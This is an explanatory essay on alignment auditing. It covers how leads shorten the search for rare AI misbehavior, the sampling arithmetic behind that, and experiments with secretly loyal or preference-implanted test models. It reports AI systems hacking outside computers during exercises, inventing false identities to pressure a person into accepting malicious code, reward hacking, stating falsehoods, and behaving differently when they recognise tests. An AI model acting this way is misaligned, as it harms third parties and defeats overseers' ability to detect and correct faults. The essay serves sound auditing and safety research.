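# What auditors know about AI misbehavior before they start looking

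## What an auditor looks for, and what a lead can say about it

An audit of an AI system is a systematic investigation of whether and how it misbehaves. Auditors usually study a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They give this target model a range of inputs and study its behavior. Auditors with more access also read transcripts (records of the model's conversations and tasks) and examine its training data or internal workings. What counts as misbehavior depends on the system's rules, written or unwritten. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting faults, includes anything that allows a breach of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers both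 inventing a citation and attacking a stranger's computer.

Auditors usually start with some information. A few users may have complained, a newspaper may have run a story, or a number on a dashboard may look odd. A lead is any information about possible misbehavior that an auditor has before testing begins.

Some writers use "audit" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean independent verification of everything a leading AI company claims about safety and security, including its governance and protection against theft. The narrower task, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment auditing, is to investigate AI systems for "hidden or unintended behaviors". This differs from measuring ability. A tester can find out whether a model can write a computer virus by asking for one, but to find out whether it will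 deceive its user, the tester has to create an opportunity and see whether the model takes it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called this "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025).

### Why there is so much to search

A language model accepts any text, so no tester can try every possible input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions every day. A model also chooses its words partly at random, so one answer to an input doesn't show how the model will always respond to it. When Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to the same request, they found that the model could occasionally give the harmful answer to requests it nearly always refused.

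A model can answer the same question differently depending on the earlier conversation, the tools it has, or what the user has revealed about themselves, so there are many more possibilities to check. AuditBench is a set of 56 test models, each of which Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way so that they could score an audit of it. One of the trained behaviors is to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic could talk to that model for a week without seeing anything wrong.

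Tasks can also be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security exercises. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a test that stops after ten exchanges will miss behavior that first appears hours into a run. The exercises were also unusual because they gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic had never tested that combination before release.

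Testers examine only part of what a model might do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Their scenarios varied the goal of the research, the activity, whether the research might lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone. They found no sabotage in four models, but warned that a model might hold back until it was confident of escaping notice, or "await some other trigger". Models can also notice the test. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases. An auditor can therefore try an input that would otherwise cause misbehavior and still see good behavior.

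Misbehavior is even harder for an auditor to find when it is rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (using shortcuts that earn credit without doing the intended work). GPT-5.4 did it 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, or about once in 2,800. A random sample of a thousand conversations would probably contain no cases, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 3,500 daily.

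### The parts of a full description

An audit aims to describe a fault well enough that someone else can reproduce and repair it. Such a description has six parts: what the model does, under what condition (the trigger), whom or what the behavior favors, which version does it and since when, how often, and why. In a blind audit, the auditors start with none of these, knowing at most that something may be wrong.

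An auditor should keep the behavior, the trigger and the beneficiary apart, because they are easy to confuse. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage violence and other extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help that politician. Their training data included near misses, in which the user was not extreme or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. With the near misses, the loyalty appeared in at most one of 100 conversations about the wrong politician. A model trained without them misbehaved in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians of a similar kind. An auditor who caught either model misbehaving would see the same behavior, and would have to test similar politicians to learn whether the beneficiary was a person or a political camp. Even with the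 right user and the right politician, the loyalty appeared in only about 70% of conversations, so one conversation without misbehavior does not rule out a trigger.

Some parts can be empty. Several AuditBench models flatter the user or promote themselves in many of their answers without any special trigger, and a model that invents citations doesn't favor anyone in particular.

Identifying which version of a model misbehaved takes more than the model's name. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told them that fixing a problem requires the version, access channel and location as well as the name, yet most reporting forms collect only the name. The date matters as much, because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehavior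 often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison, however. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

A fault's frequency should be reported with the set of conversations it was measured in. A fault that shows up in a third of the conversations containing its trigger may show up in one in several thousand conversations overall. The first figure is useful to a tester trying to reproduce the fault, and the second to anyone estimating the harm.

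The cause of misbehavior may stay unknown even to the model's developer, who has the most evidence to work with. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, had explained away strong evidence that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of this habit but could not identify a single root cause.

### One misbehavior, five leads

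A lead usually fills in one or two of the six parts. For example, suppose that a popular assistant has a fault nobody knows about yet. When a user who mentions being close to retirement asks it to compare investment funds, it tends to rank the funds of one company, Northmere, first and to leave out their fees. It has done this since an update on March 3, because the new training data included Northmere's brochures for people about to retire. The fault appears in three of every ten such comparisons and in one of every 5,000 conversations overall.

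A user complains that the assistant steered her into an expensive fund and never mentioned the fees. From this, an auditor can learn roughly what the behavior is. But the user leaves out her remark about retiring next spring because she doesn't know it made a difference, and she can't know that the assistant steered other people to Northmere too.

Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The input tells the assistant to play a Northmere salesman on commission, and the assistant says that the funds have no fees. The auditor can now run that input as often as needed. But real customers do not ask the assistant to play a salesman, and the answer mentions Northmere because the poster's question did. The jailbreak may even exploit a different fault from the one the auditor is looking for.

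An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A financial adviser's office files an incident report saying that on May 14 the AI assistant in its software put a client's savings into a Northmere fund without showing the fees. The report names the assistant's version and attaches the transcript. The trigger is somewhere in the transcript, but an auditor can't tell from the transcript alone whether it was the client's home town, the adviser's phrasing or one of many other details.

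A newspaper then finds nine readers with the same experience. By comparing their cases, the reporter learns that all nine involve the same company, Northmere. The reporter may also notice that all nine readers are near retirement, but could miss this if most of the paper's readers are that age anyway. The paper chose these cases because they had gone wrong, so the reporter can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

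The developer has an output statistic showing that the share of fund comparisons with Northmere in first place rose from 4% to 7% in the week of March 3. The statistic gives the exact date and size of the change, but it doesn't show that any answer was bad. Northmere might have cut its prices that week, which could justify the higher rankings.

| Lead | What it does | Trigger | Whom it favors | Version and start | How often | Why |
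|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Roughly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jailbreak | Yes, if it is the same fault | An artificial one | No | No | No | No |
| Incident report | Yes | Buried in the transcript | In one case | Version, not start | No | No |
| News story | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| Output statistic | No | No | A hint | Start | Size of the change | No |

Real leads vary, and a careful complainant can supply more than a careless reporter. The last column is typically empty, though, because finding a cause usually requires the training data or experiments on the model itself.

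### Misuse and unprompted misbehavior

In the Northmere case, the person who wrote the jailbreak wanted the bad answer, which surprised everybody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, makes the same distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. In misuse, the user seeks something harmful and the model fails to refuse, whereas in unprompted misbehavior the model adds the harm itself to a legitimate request.

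It is not always clear whether a behavior counts as unprompted. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times on several models. In 10 runs the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and in the worst case one invented false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the behavior as arising "without specific prompting". But AISI had set a hacking task, opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' safety filters. It seems right to call the behavior unprompted, since no one requested the harmful steps, and to treat the hacking task as part of the trigger. An auditor who tried only office correspondence would be unlikely to find it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy,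 2026) raises the related difficulty that an audit may cover only use "within reason", and somebody then has to decide what that includes.

An auditor should try different inputs for misuse than for unprompted misbehavior. For misuse, the auditor should try the inputs attackers would use, and the frequency depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they work. For unprompted misbehavior, the auditor should try ordinary requests, and a collection of provocative prompts is a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. One had the new model write the next reply in ordinary past conversations, and the other used prompts that had provoked bad answers before. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary conversations predicted the right direction 92%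 of the time and the provocative prompts 54%, little better than chance.

### Who holds which lead

Auditors describe access with a few standard terms, set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only submit queries and read the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's internal teams have white-box access, regulators and trusted outside firms usually have a level in between, and independent researchers, civil society and users have only black-box access.

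Developers have the logs, output statistics, training data and user complaints, but their view still has gaps. The study by Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but left out business customers, outside software that calls the model, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. The sample would not have included a fault that appeared only in a financial adviser's software.

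Government testers get access that the public lacks, but developers largely set the limits. AISI can test models with the safety filters off. For the sabotage study, it could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, and its sample of real use came from its own staff's work with Claude. Time is also short. AISI and the testing organization Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Testers also find leads themselves. AISI discovered its July incident because a security alarm detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

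Outsiders work from complaints, the press, public incident databases and jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues report that many jailbreaks turn up on social media. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Outsiders need the developer's consent to go further. For example, the independent evaluator METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents, including their transcripts, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Public collections of chats can partly replace private logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using one of these, WildChat, the results were weaker but still informative.

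These groups do not readily share leads with each other. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving reports of AI faults do not share them by default, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to withhold important information. In the Northmere case, an auditor working from the newspaper story would know the company but not the date of the update. The developer would know the date but would have no particular reason to look at Northmere until someone on its staff read the story.

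## Calculating how much a lead shortens the search

A lead saves work by raising the share of tests in which the misbehavior appears, and an auditor can calculate the saving with elementary probability. Suppose an AI assistant does jobs on people's computers, such as sorting photos or repairing software, and in one task out of every 100,000 it deletes the user's backups without asking. An auditor who knows nothing about this runs tasks chosen at random from general use and checks what the assistant did.

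### How many samples it takes to see a rare behavior

Call the share of samples that show the behavior p. A single sample fails to show it with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the auditor has to bring the chance of seeing nothing down to 5%:

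(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3. When p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p, or 300,000 tasks for the deleted backups. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that the average wait for a first occurrence is 1/p, which here is 100,000 tasks. An auditor who stops after 100,000 tasks has a 37% chance of having seen no deletions.

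Real misbehavior can be nearly this rare. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies presented something as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, and 3.7 of every 100,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm. By the formula, an auditor would need about 930 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the first kind, and about 81,000 for the second.

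An audit may also need more than one sighting to notice a new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would need at least ten, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, about 700,000 samples were enough to notice a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 35,000 replies, whereas the formula for a single sighting gives 1 in 230,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

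The same formula helps an auditor interpret a clean result. If n samples contain no misbehavior, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. After 3,000 clean tasks from general use, the auditor in the example can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the true rate.

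### How a lead changes the number

Now suppose the auditor learns that all the deletions happen during database maintenance, which makes up 1% of the assistant's tasks. The rate among those tasks is then 1 in 1,000, so the auditor needs about 3,000 samples. With a better lead, the auditor also knows that the trigger is a nearly full disk during database maintenance. Under that condition the assistant deletes the backups in one task out of ten, so 29 samples are enough.

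The rate ratio is the rate of the misbehavior in the narrowed search divided by its rate in general use. It is 100 for the domain lead and 10,000 for the trigger lead, and the number of samples needed falls by about the same factor. An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing either rate, by dividing the share of the misbehavior that the narrowed search includes by the share of general use it covers. If database work accounted for only half of the deletions, the ratio would be 0.5/0.01, or 50. For the trigger in the Northmere case, it is 0.3 divided by 1/5,000, or 1,500.

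Some leads supply a list of possible triggers without showing which one is right. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) analyzes this kind of search for backdoors, which are triggers that somebody has planted in a model. The auditor draws enough candidates to include one that works and tests each several times, so the total number of tests is the number of candidates multiplied by the number of tests per candidate. If a transcript of one deletion contained 100 details that might be the trigger, testing each 29 times would take 2,900 tasks, about as many as the domain lead requires. Testing each detail once would not be enough, because even the real trigger produces a deletion only one time in ten.

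### When the lead may be wrong

Suppose the database lead has only a 60% chance of being right, and that otherwise the deletions happen in some other kind of task. The auditor runs 3,000 database tasks and, if the lead turns out to be wrong, goes on to the general search. The expected cost is

3,000 + 0.4 × 300,000 = 123,000 tasks

The lead therefore shortens the search by a factor of 2.4, not 100. (Strictly, the auditor should add about 9,000 tasks for the 5% chance that a correct lead shows nothing in the first 3,000.)

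Nearly all of these tasks come from the cases in which the lead is wrong, so a more precise lead hardly helps. A trigger lead with the same 60% reliability takes 29 + 120,000 tasks, which shortens the search by a factor of 2.5. Under this plan, a lead with a 40% chance of being wrong can't shorten the search by more than that, because the factor can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of error.

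| Chance that the lead is right | Tasks with the domain lead | Saving | Tasks with the trigger lead | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 123,000 | 2.4 times | 120,000 | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 33,000 | 9 times | 30,000 | 10 times |
| 99% | 6,000 | 50 times | 3,000 | 99 times |
| 100% | 3,000 | 100 times | 29 | 10,000 times |

An auditor with a precise but doubtful lead may gain more from checking its source than from making it more precise. Raising confidence in the domain lead from 60% to 90% saves 90,000 tasks, while learning the trigger with confidence still at 60% saves only 3,000.

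A doubtful lead is still worth testing first because the test takes relatively few tasks. Running 3,000 tasks for a chance to avoid 300,000 shortens the search on average if the lead has more than a 1% chance of being right. The lead matters even more to an auditor who can't run the general search. With only 3,000 tasks, a search of database work has a 57% chance of finding a deletion (60% × 95%), compared with 3% for a random search. These calculations cover only test runs and leave out the risk that a wrong lead distracts auditors from other evidence.

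### Weighing rival explanations

The auditor should revise the 60% as results come in. Suppose the first 1,000 database tasks show no deletions. If the lead is right, the probability of this result is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. If the deletions happen elsewhere, the probability is 100%. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.37.

To update the odds that the lead is right, the auditor multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.37 gives 0.55, or a 36% chance. After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance is 7%.

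The auditor can also use this calculation to decide when to give up on the lead. A random task from general use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a deletion, whether or not the lead is right. A database task has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the lead is right and none if it is wrong. Database tasks are therefore more likely to show a deletion until the lead's chance of being right falls to 1%. That takes about 5,000 database tasks without a deletion, so stopping at 3,000 is a little early.

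Srivastava proves that, for two hypotheses that start out equally likely, no rule makes fewer mistakes than choosing the one under which the evidence was more probable. But even this rule is of little use when both hypotheses predict nearly the same evidence. If an auditor had to decide from 1,000 random tasks whether an assistant had the backup fault or was harmless, the rule would be wrong 49.5% of the time.

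### Forecasting rates too low to measure

To plan a search this way, an auditor needs some idea of p. Finding a jailbreak shows that an input can cause a failure, but not how often the failure happens, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. A test that finds no failures sets only an upper limit on p.

Jones and colleagues get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each input came to causing the behavior. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behavior. The researchers estimate this by sampling many answers, or more cheaply by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer. If n inputs have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

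1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each input.

Much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, among the top scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to inputs rarer than any they tested. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

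That is accurate enough to tell a developer whether to worry, but a tenfold error in p is also a tenfold error in the number of samples. The line was fitted to only ten points, and the forecasts varied with which inputs were in the test. Jones and colleagues also drew the test inputs and the simulated deployment inputs from the same source, and a real auditor can't assume that the two will match. Forecasts based on real conversations can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 21 times as high. An auditor relying on the forecast would have planned for 176,000 samples when 8,500 were enough.

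Some newer methods make the behavior more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one, so a harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires white-box access, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack.

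*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only black-box access. To estimate how often a model writes absurdly long answers, the researchers look for inputs that produce fairly long ones, search near those for inputs that produce longer ones, and so on. Multiplying the proportions that pass each stage gives the overall rate, so five stages with a pass rate of one in ten would give a rate of 1 in 100,000. As few as 200 test runs can be enough. But the method depends on behavior that varies by degree, as answer length does, and the assistant either deletes the backups or doesn't. The inputs are also artificial, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

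An auditor without a lead might hope to use such methods instead. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. It uses 21 cases in which a small model shows a behavior at a rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 answers to a fixed prompt. A method has to make the behavior appear at least 10% of the time while keeping the examples typical of the original model. For the rarest behaviors, this requires a rate ratio of 10,000, the same as the trigger lead provides in the backup example.

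No method used little computing and also produced examples like those the model produces by itself. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little computing, but the examples were different. Training the model on real examples worked better with enough computing, but for the rarest behaviors, finding each example takes about 100,000 answers. For now, a reliable lead to the trigger gives an auditor something that these methods can't produce with little computing.

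### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula overstates what an auditor learns from samples that are not independent. Suppose the 300,000 tasks come from 3,000 customers, and a deletion can happen only if a customer has set up the computer in a certain way. The auditor may then learn little more from a hundred tasks from one customer than from a single task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes this kind of dependence as one of the uncertainties in estimating failure rates, which differ from user to user.

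Repeating a single prompt is an extreme case. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to get around the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer. With the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 28%. An auditor could ask the original question 300,000 times without finding this weakness.

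The calculation must also account for errors by the judge, usually another language model that decides whether each sample shows the behavior. If the judge misses half of the deletions, the auditor needs twice as many samples. False alarms are a bigger problem when the behavior is rare. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one innocent task in 1,000. The general search of 300,000 tasks will then produce about 3 real deletions and 300 false alarms, while 3,000 database tasks will produce about 3 of each. With the trigger, 29 tasks will produce about 3 real deletions and almost certainly no false alarms. A good lead therefore reduces both the number of tasks to run and the number of flagged samples to read. Reading those samples still matters, because a flag on a database task is only twice as likely if the database lead is right. An unread flag therefore raises the probability that the lead is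 right from 60% to just 75%.

Sometimes nobody can confirm a flag by reading the flagged output, so the auditor has to show that there are more flags than false alarms alone would produce. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many queries are needed for a related problem, catching a service that secretly answers some queries with a different model from the one it advertises. If the substitute answers a tenth as large a share of queries, detecting it takes about ten times as many queries when its answers are easy to tell from the genuine model's, and about a hundred times as many when the genuine model often gives similar answers.

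A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Srivastava considers models whose misbehavior has a trigger that is rare in tests but common in real use, like snow for a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in dry weather. If an auditor expects to meet the trigger about once or less in the whole test, no method that only chooses inputs and reads outputs can reliably estimate the real risk in every such case.

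A model that recognizes tests could create this problem by itself. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. But if the assistant recognized 99% of the auditor's database tasks as tests and left the backups alone in all of those, the rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The auditor would again need 300,000 tasks, so the lead wouldn't have shortened the search. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk, since GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests. An auditor with a domain lead should look for real tasks from that domain to replay before writing new ones.

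## Experiments in which auditors were told different amounts

The backup example assumed that an auditor who learns the trigger can immediately write tests for it. To see how well auditors do in practice, researchers tell them only some of the facts about a test model. Most of these auditors are AI models, because they can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer from earlier runs.

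### Five levels of knowledge about a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge most directly. They built models of three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each secretly loyal to one politician. They audited each size at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table pairs each level with a real-world lead that could give an auditor the same knowledge. The last column shows how often a fixed set of prompts exposed the loyalty.

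| Level | What the auditor knows | Real lead that could supply it | Successes in 450 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | None (a blind audit) | 0 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to somebody | A general warning about this kind of fault | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the trigger | An incident report with the names removed | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | A news story that compares several cases | 21 |
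| 5 | The trigger and the politician | A full transcript, once somebody has worked out which details matter | 52 |

The fixed prompts covered five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the opening words of its answer, writing the opening words of its private notes, removing the chat format, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. The researchers wrote 10 prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times. This produced 30 answers per technique for each model size, or 450 per level across the five techniques and three sizes.

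None of the answers at levels 1 to 3 revealed the loyalty, although the auditor at level 3 knew the trigger. The overall success rate was 4.7% at level 4 and 11.6% at level 5. At level 4, rates for individual techniques on individual models ranged from 0% to 17%. By the formula in the previous section, an auditor would need about 63 answers at level 4 and 25 at level 5 for a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent, so the real numbers needed are probably higher. Untrained versions of the same models produced no successes at any level.

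Lamerton and Roger also used Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor model invents a situation and plays both the user and the surrounding software, the target model responds, and a third model judges the transcript. The researchers ran 20 of these audits for each model at each level and read transcripts themselves. At levels 1 to 3, Petri never drew out the loyalty. At level 4, the judge still gave trained and untrained models about the same scores.

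At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40% of runs with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. It appeared in 70% of runs with a variant of the middle model trained without near misses. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs, compared with 40% for the trained version. Apparently a small model with weak safeguards will go along with an angry user with or without loyalty training.

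An auditor who knows both facts therefore still has to show that the model does more for this politician than for others. Lamerton and Roger did this for the middle model by repeating the level 5 prompts with four other politicians' names. The loyalty appeared in 9 of 50 answers with the right name and in 2 to 4 of 50 with the other names. The same comparison with Petri at level 4 showed no meaningful difference, because the loyalty appeared too rarely for any politician to stand out.

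Petri can still fail when told both facts. The researchers made three further versions of the middle model, which showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations written to trigger it, but Petri drew it out in only 3 of 60 runs. Lamerton and Roger suspect that training produced an especially narrow behavior, which Petri's improvised conversations often miss. If so, the description of the trigger as "an angry user with extreme views who wants to help this politician" was correct but too coarse. A verbatim transcript of a real case would preserve details that such a summary leaves out.

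### Why the trigger alone did not help

In the backup example, knowing the trigger cut the search by a factor of 10,000. In the loyalty experiment, knowing the trigger produced nothing, mainly because the trigger included the politician. The instructions for Petri at level 3 listed three conditions: the user has extreme tendencies, the user wants to do something in the real world that would help "the target entity", and the situation looks real. The auditor could not act out the second condition without naming an entity, so it had to guess that part of the trigger.

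Lamerton and Roger describe the resulting search as a grid of possible triggers and possible beneficiaries, and suggest around 20 Petri runs for each combination. If there are 50 plausible triggers and the beneficiary could be any of 200 politicians, the full grid takes 200,000 runs. Knowing the trigger reduces this to 4,000 runs, and knowing the politician reduces it to 1,000. An auditor who can do only 20 runs would probably still find nothing in either case.

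In the Northmere case, an auditor who knows only that the fault affects people near retirement can pose as such a person, ask for a comparison of funds, and see Northmere at the top of the list in about three answers out of ten. The auditor doesn't have to name the company in the question, as they would have to name the politician. An auditor who knows the trigger but not the beneficiary should therefore consider whether the behavior would reveal the beneficiary. If it wouldn't, the next step is to list candidates and try the trigger with each one.

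Another weakness of the fixed prompts was that most asked the model to describe its loyalty, with questions such as "Who are you secretly loyal to?", rather than creating a situation in which it would act on that loyalty. Prompts written with knowledge of the trigger were worded differently but did not activate it. A model that reliably behaves in a certain way may still be unable to report that it does.

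The scoring also favored level 4. An answer counted as a success only if it contained the right politician, trigger and behavior. The question already named the politician at level 4, while at level 3 the model had to supply the name. The researchers had good reason to be strict, because models readily invent secret loyalties under this kind of questioning. When they read the 106 answers that the automatic judge had flagged, they found 35 false alarms. But they could recognize a false confession because they knew the true answer. An auditor at level 2 who collected several different confessions could not check them this way.

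Besides the two facts, the level 5 instructions told Petri to play an ordinary, angry supporter who feels that the system has failed the politician, and to expect the model to drop its safeguards. The instructions for levels 3 and 4 described what to look for without suggesting a role, so some of the jump at level 5 may come from the added advice. Lamerton and Roger did not test an auditor that had the trigger, the acting advice and a list of politicians to try. Such an auditor might have done much better than the one at level 3.

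### Anthropic's three auditing agents

Earlier results are often a useful reference point, though AI auditors have improved since. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on three auditing agents (AI programs that plan and carry out an audit by themselves), each given a different task and a different amount of information.

An investigator agent had the least information. Its task, which Anthropic had previously given to human research teams, was to uncover the goal of a model trained to keep that goal secret. The agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data, and use interpretability tools, which give a readable picture of a model's internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

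For comparison, if four independent runs each had a 13% chance of producing a correct finding, at least one would do so 43% of the time. But an auditor would still have to pick out the correct finding from the wrong ones, and without a lead would have little evidence for choosing. A second source of evidence, even a vague complaint, could help.

This agent was like a developer with full access to its own model and no lead. Anthropic found that searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were key to winning. Outside auditors usually have neither the data nor the tools, so the 13% understates how much they depend on leads.

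The evaluation agent was given a specific behavior to look for, as an auditor might be after a clear complaint that a model flatters its users. It had to design, program and run a test for that behavior. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviors.

Anthropic built the last agent for a broad search, like a routine check before release. The agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel without targeting a particular behavior. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviors by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review.

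The 13% and 88% come from agents doing different jobs, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much it helps to know the behavior. The investigator had to find out what was wrong, while the evaluation agent had to build a test for something it already knew about. If Anthropic had told the investigator the hidden goal, it would have had nothing left to find. The 7 out of 10 counts behaviors, not runs, and includes a person's work in reading the output. The target models and tools also differed between the tasks. To measure directly how much a lead helps, the same auditor would need to work on the same models with and without it.

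Anthropic also used the hidden-goal game while developing the investigator, so the 13% and 42% may be somewhat too high. The 88% is probably the most useful figure for an auditor who already has a lead. Even in 2025, an AI agent could usually turn a named behavior into a working test.

### Knowing the kind of bias but not its topic

Many leads fall between these cases. A company might hear from staff that a model adapted by a contractor "seems to push certain products", without anyone remembering which. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested auditors who knew about this much. The researchers gave small models a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The models expressed the preference when the conversation turned to favorite animals or sodas, and hardly ever otherwise.

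The researchers rewrote Petri's instructions, telling it that the model had a hidden preference for something and advising it to ask short questions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In 30 sessions per model, Petri correctly named owls in 37% and Fanta in 33%. The automated auditor that comes with AuditBench correctly named them in 13% and 17%, respectively.

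Talaei and colleagues say that neither auditor knew even the general category. However, some of Petri's instructions listed everyday categories to try, including animals, drinks and brands. These may have made the search easier than it would be for a preference about, say, insurance or immigration. The researchers also say that the standard version of Petri, which looks for harmful behavior such as deception, would have done worse. The 37% and 33% are therefore partly due to a search designed for this kind of fault.

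Knowing the topic would have saved much more work. The Fanta model answered "Fanta" to about half of the questions about favorite sodas, so an auditor who asked five such questions would have had a 97% chance of getting that answer at least once. An auditor who didn't know the topic and found the preference in 33% of Petri sessions would need eight sessions, each with up to 30 turns, for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A single customer complaint that the assistant "keeps recommending Fanta" could have revealed the preference without any of those sessions.

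An auditor who ran those eight sessions would also have to know which conclusion to believe, because Petri sometimes reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had implanted. Talaei and colleagues therefore devised a method to make the real preference show up consistently. The method needs no information about the topic.

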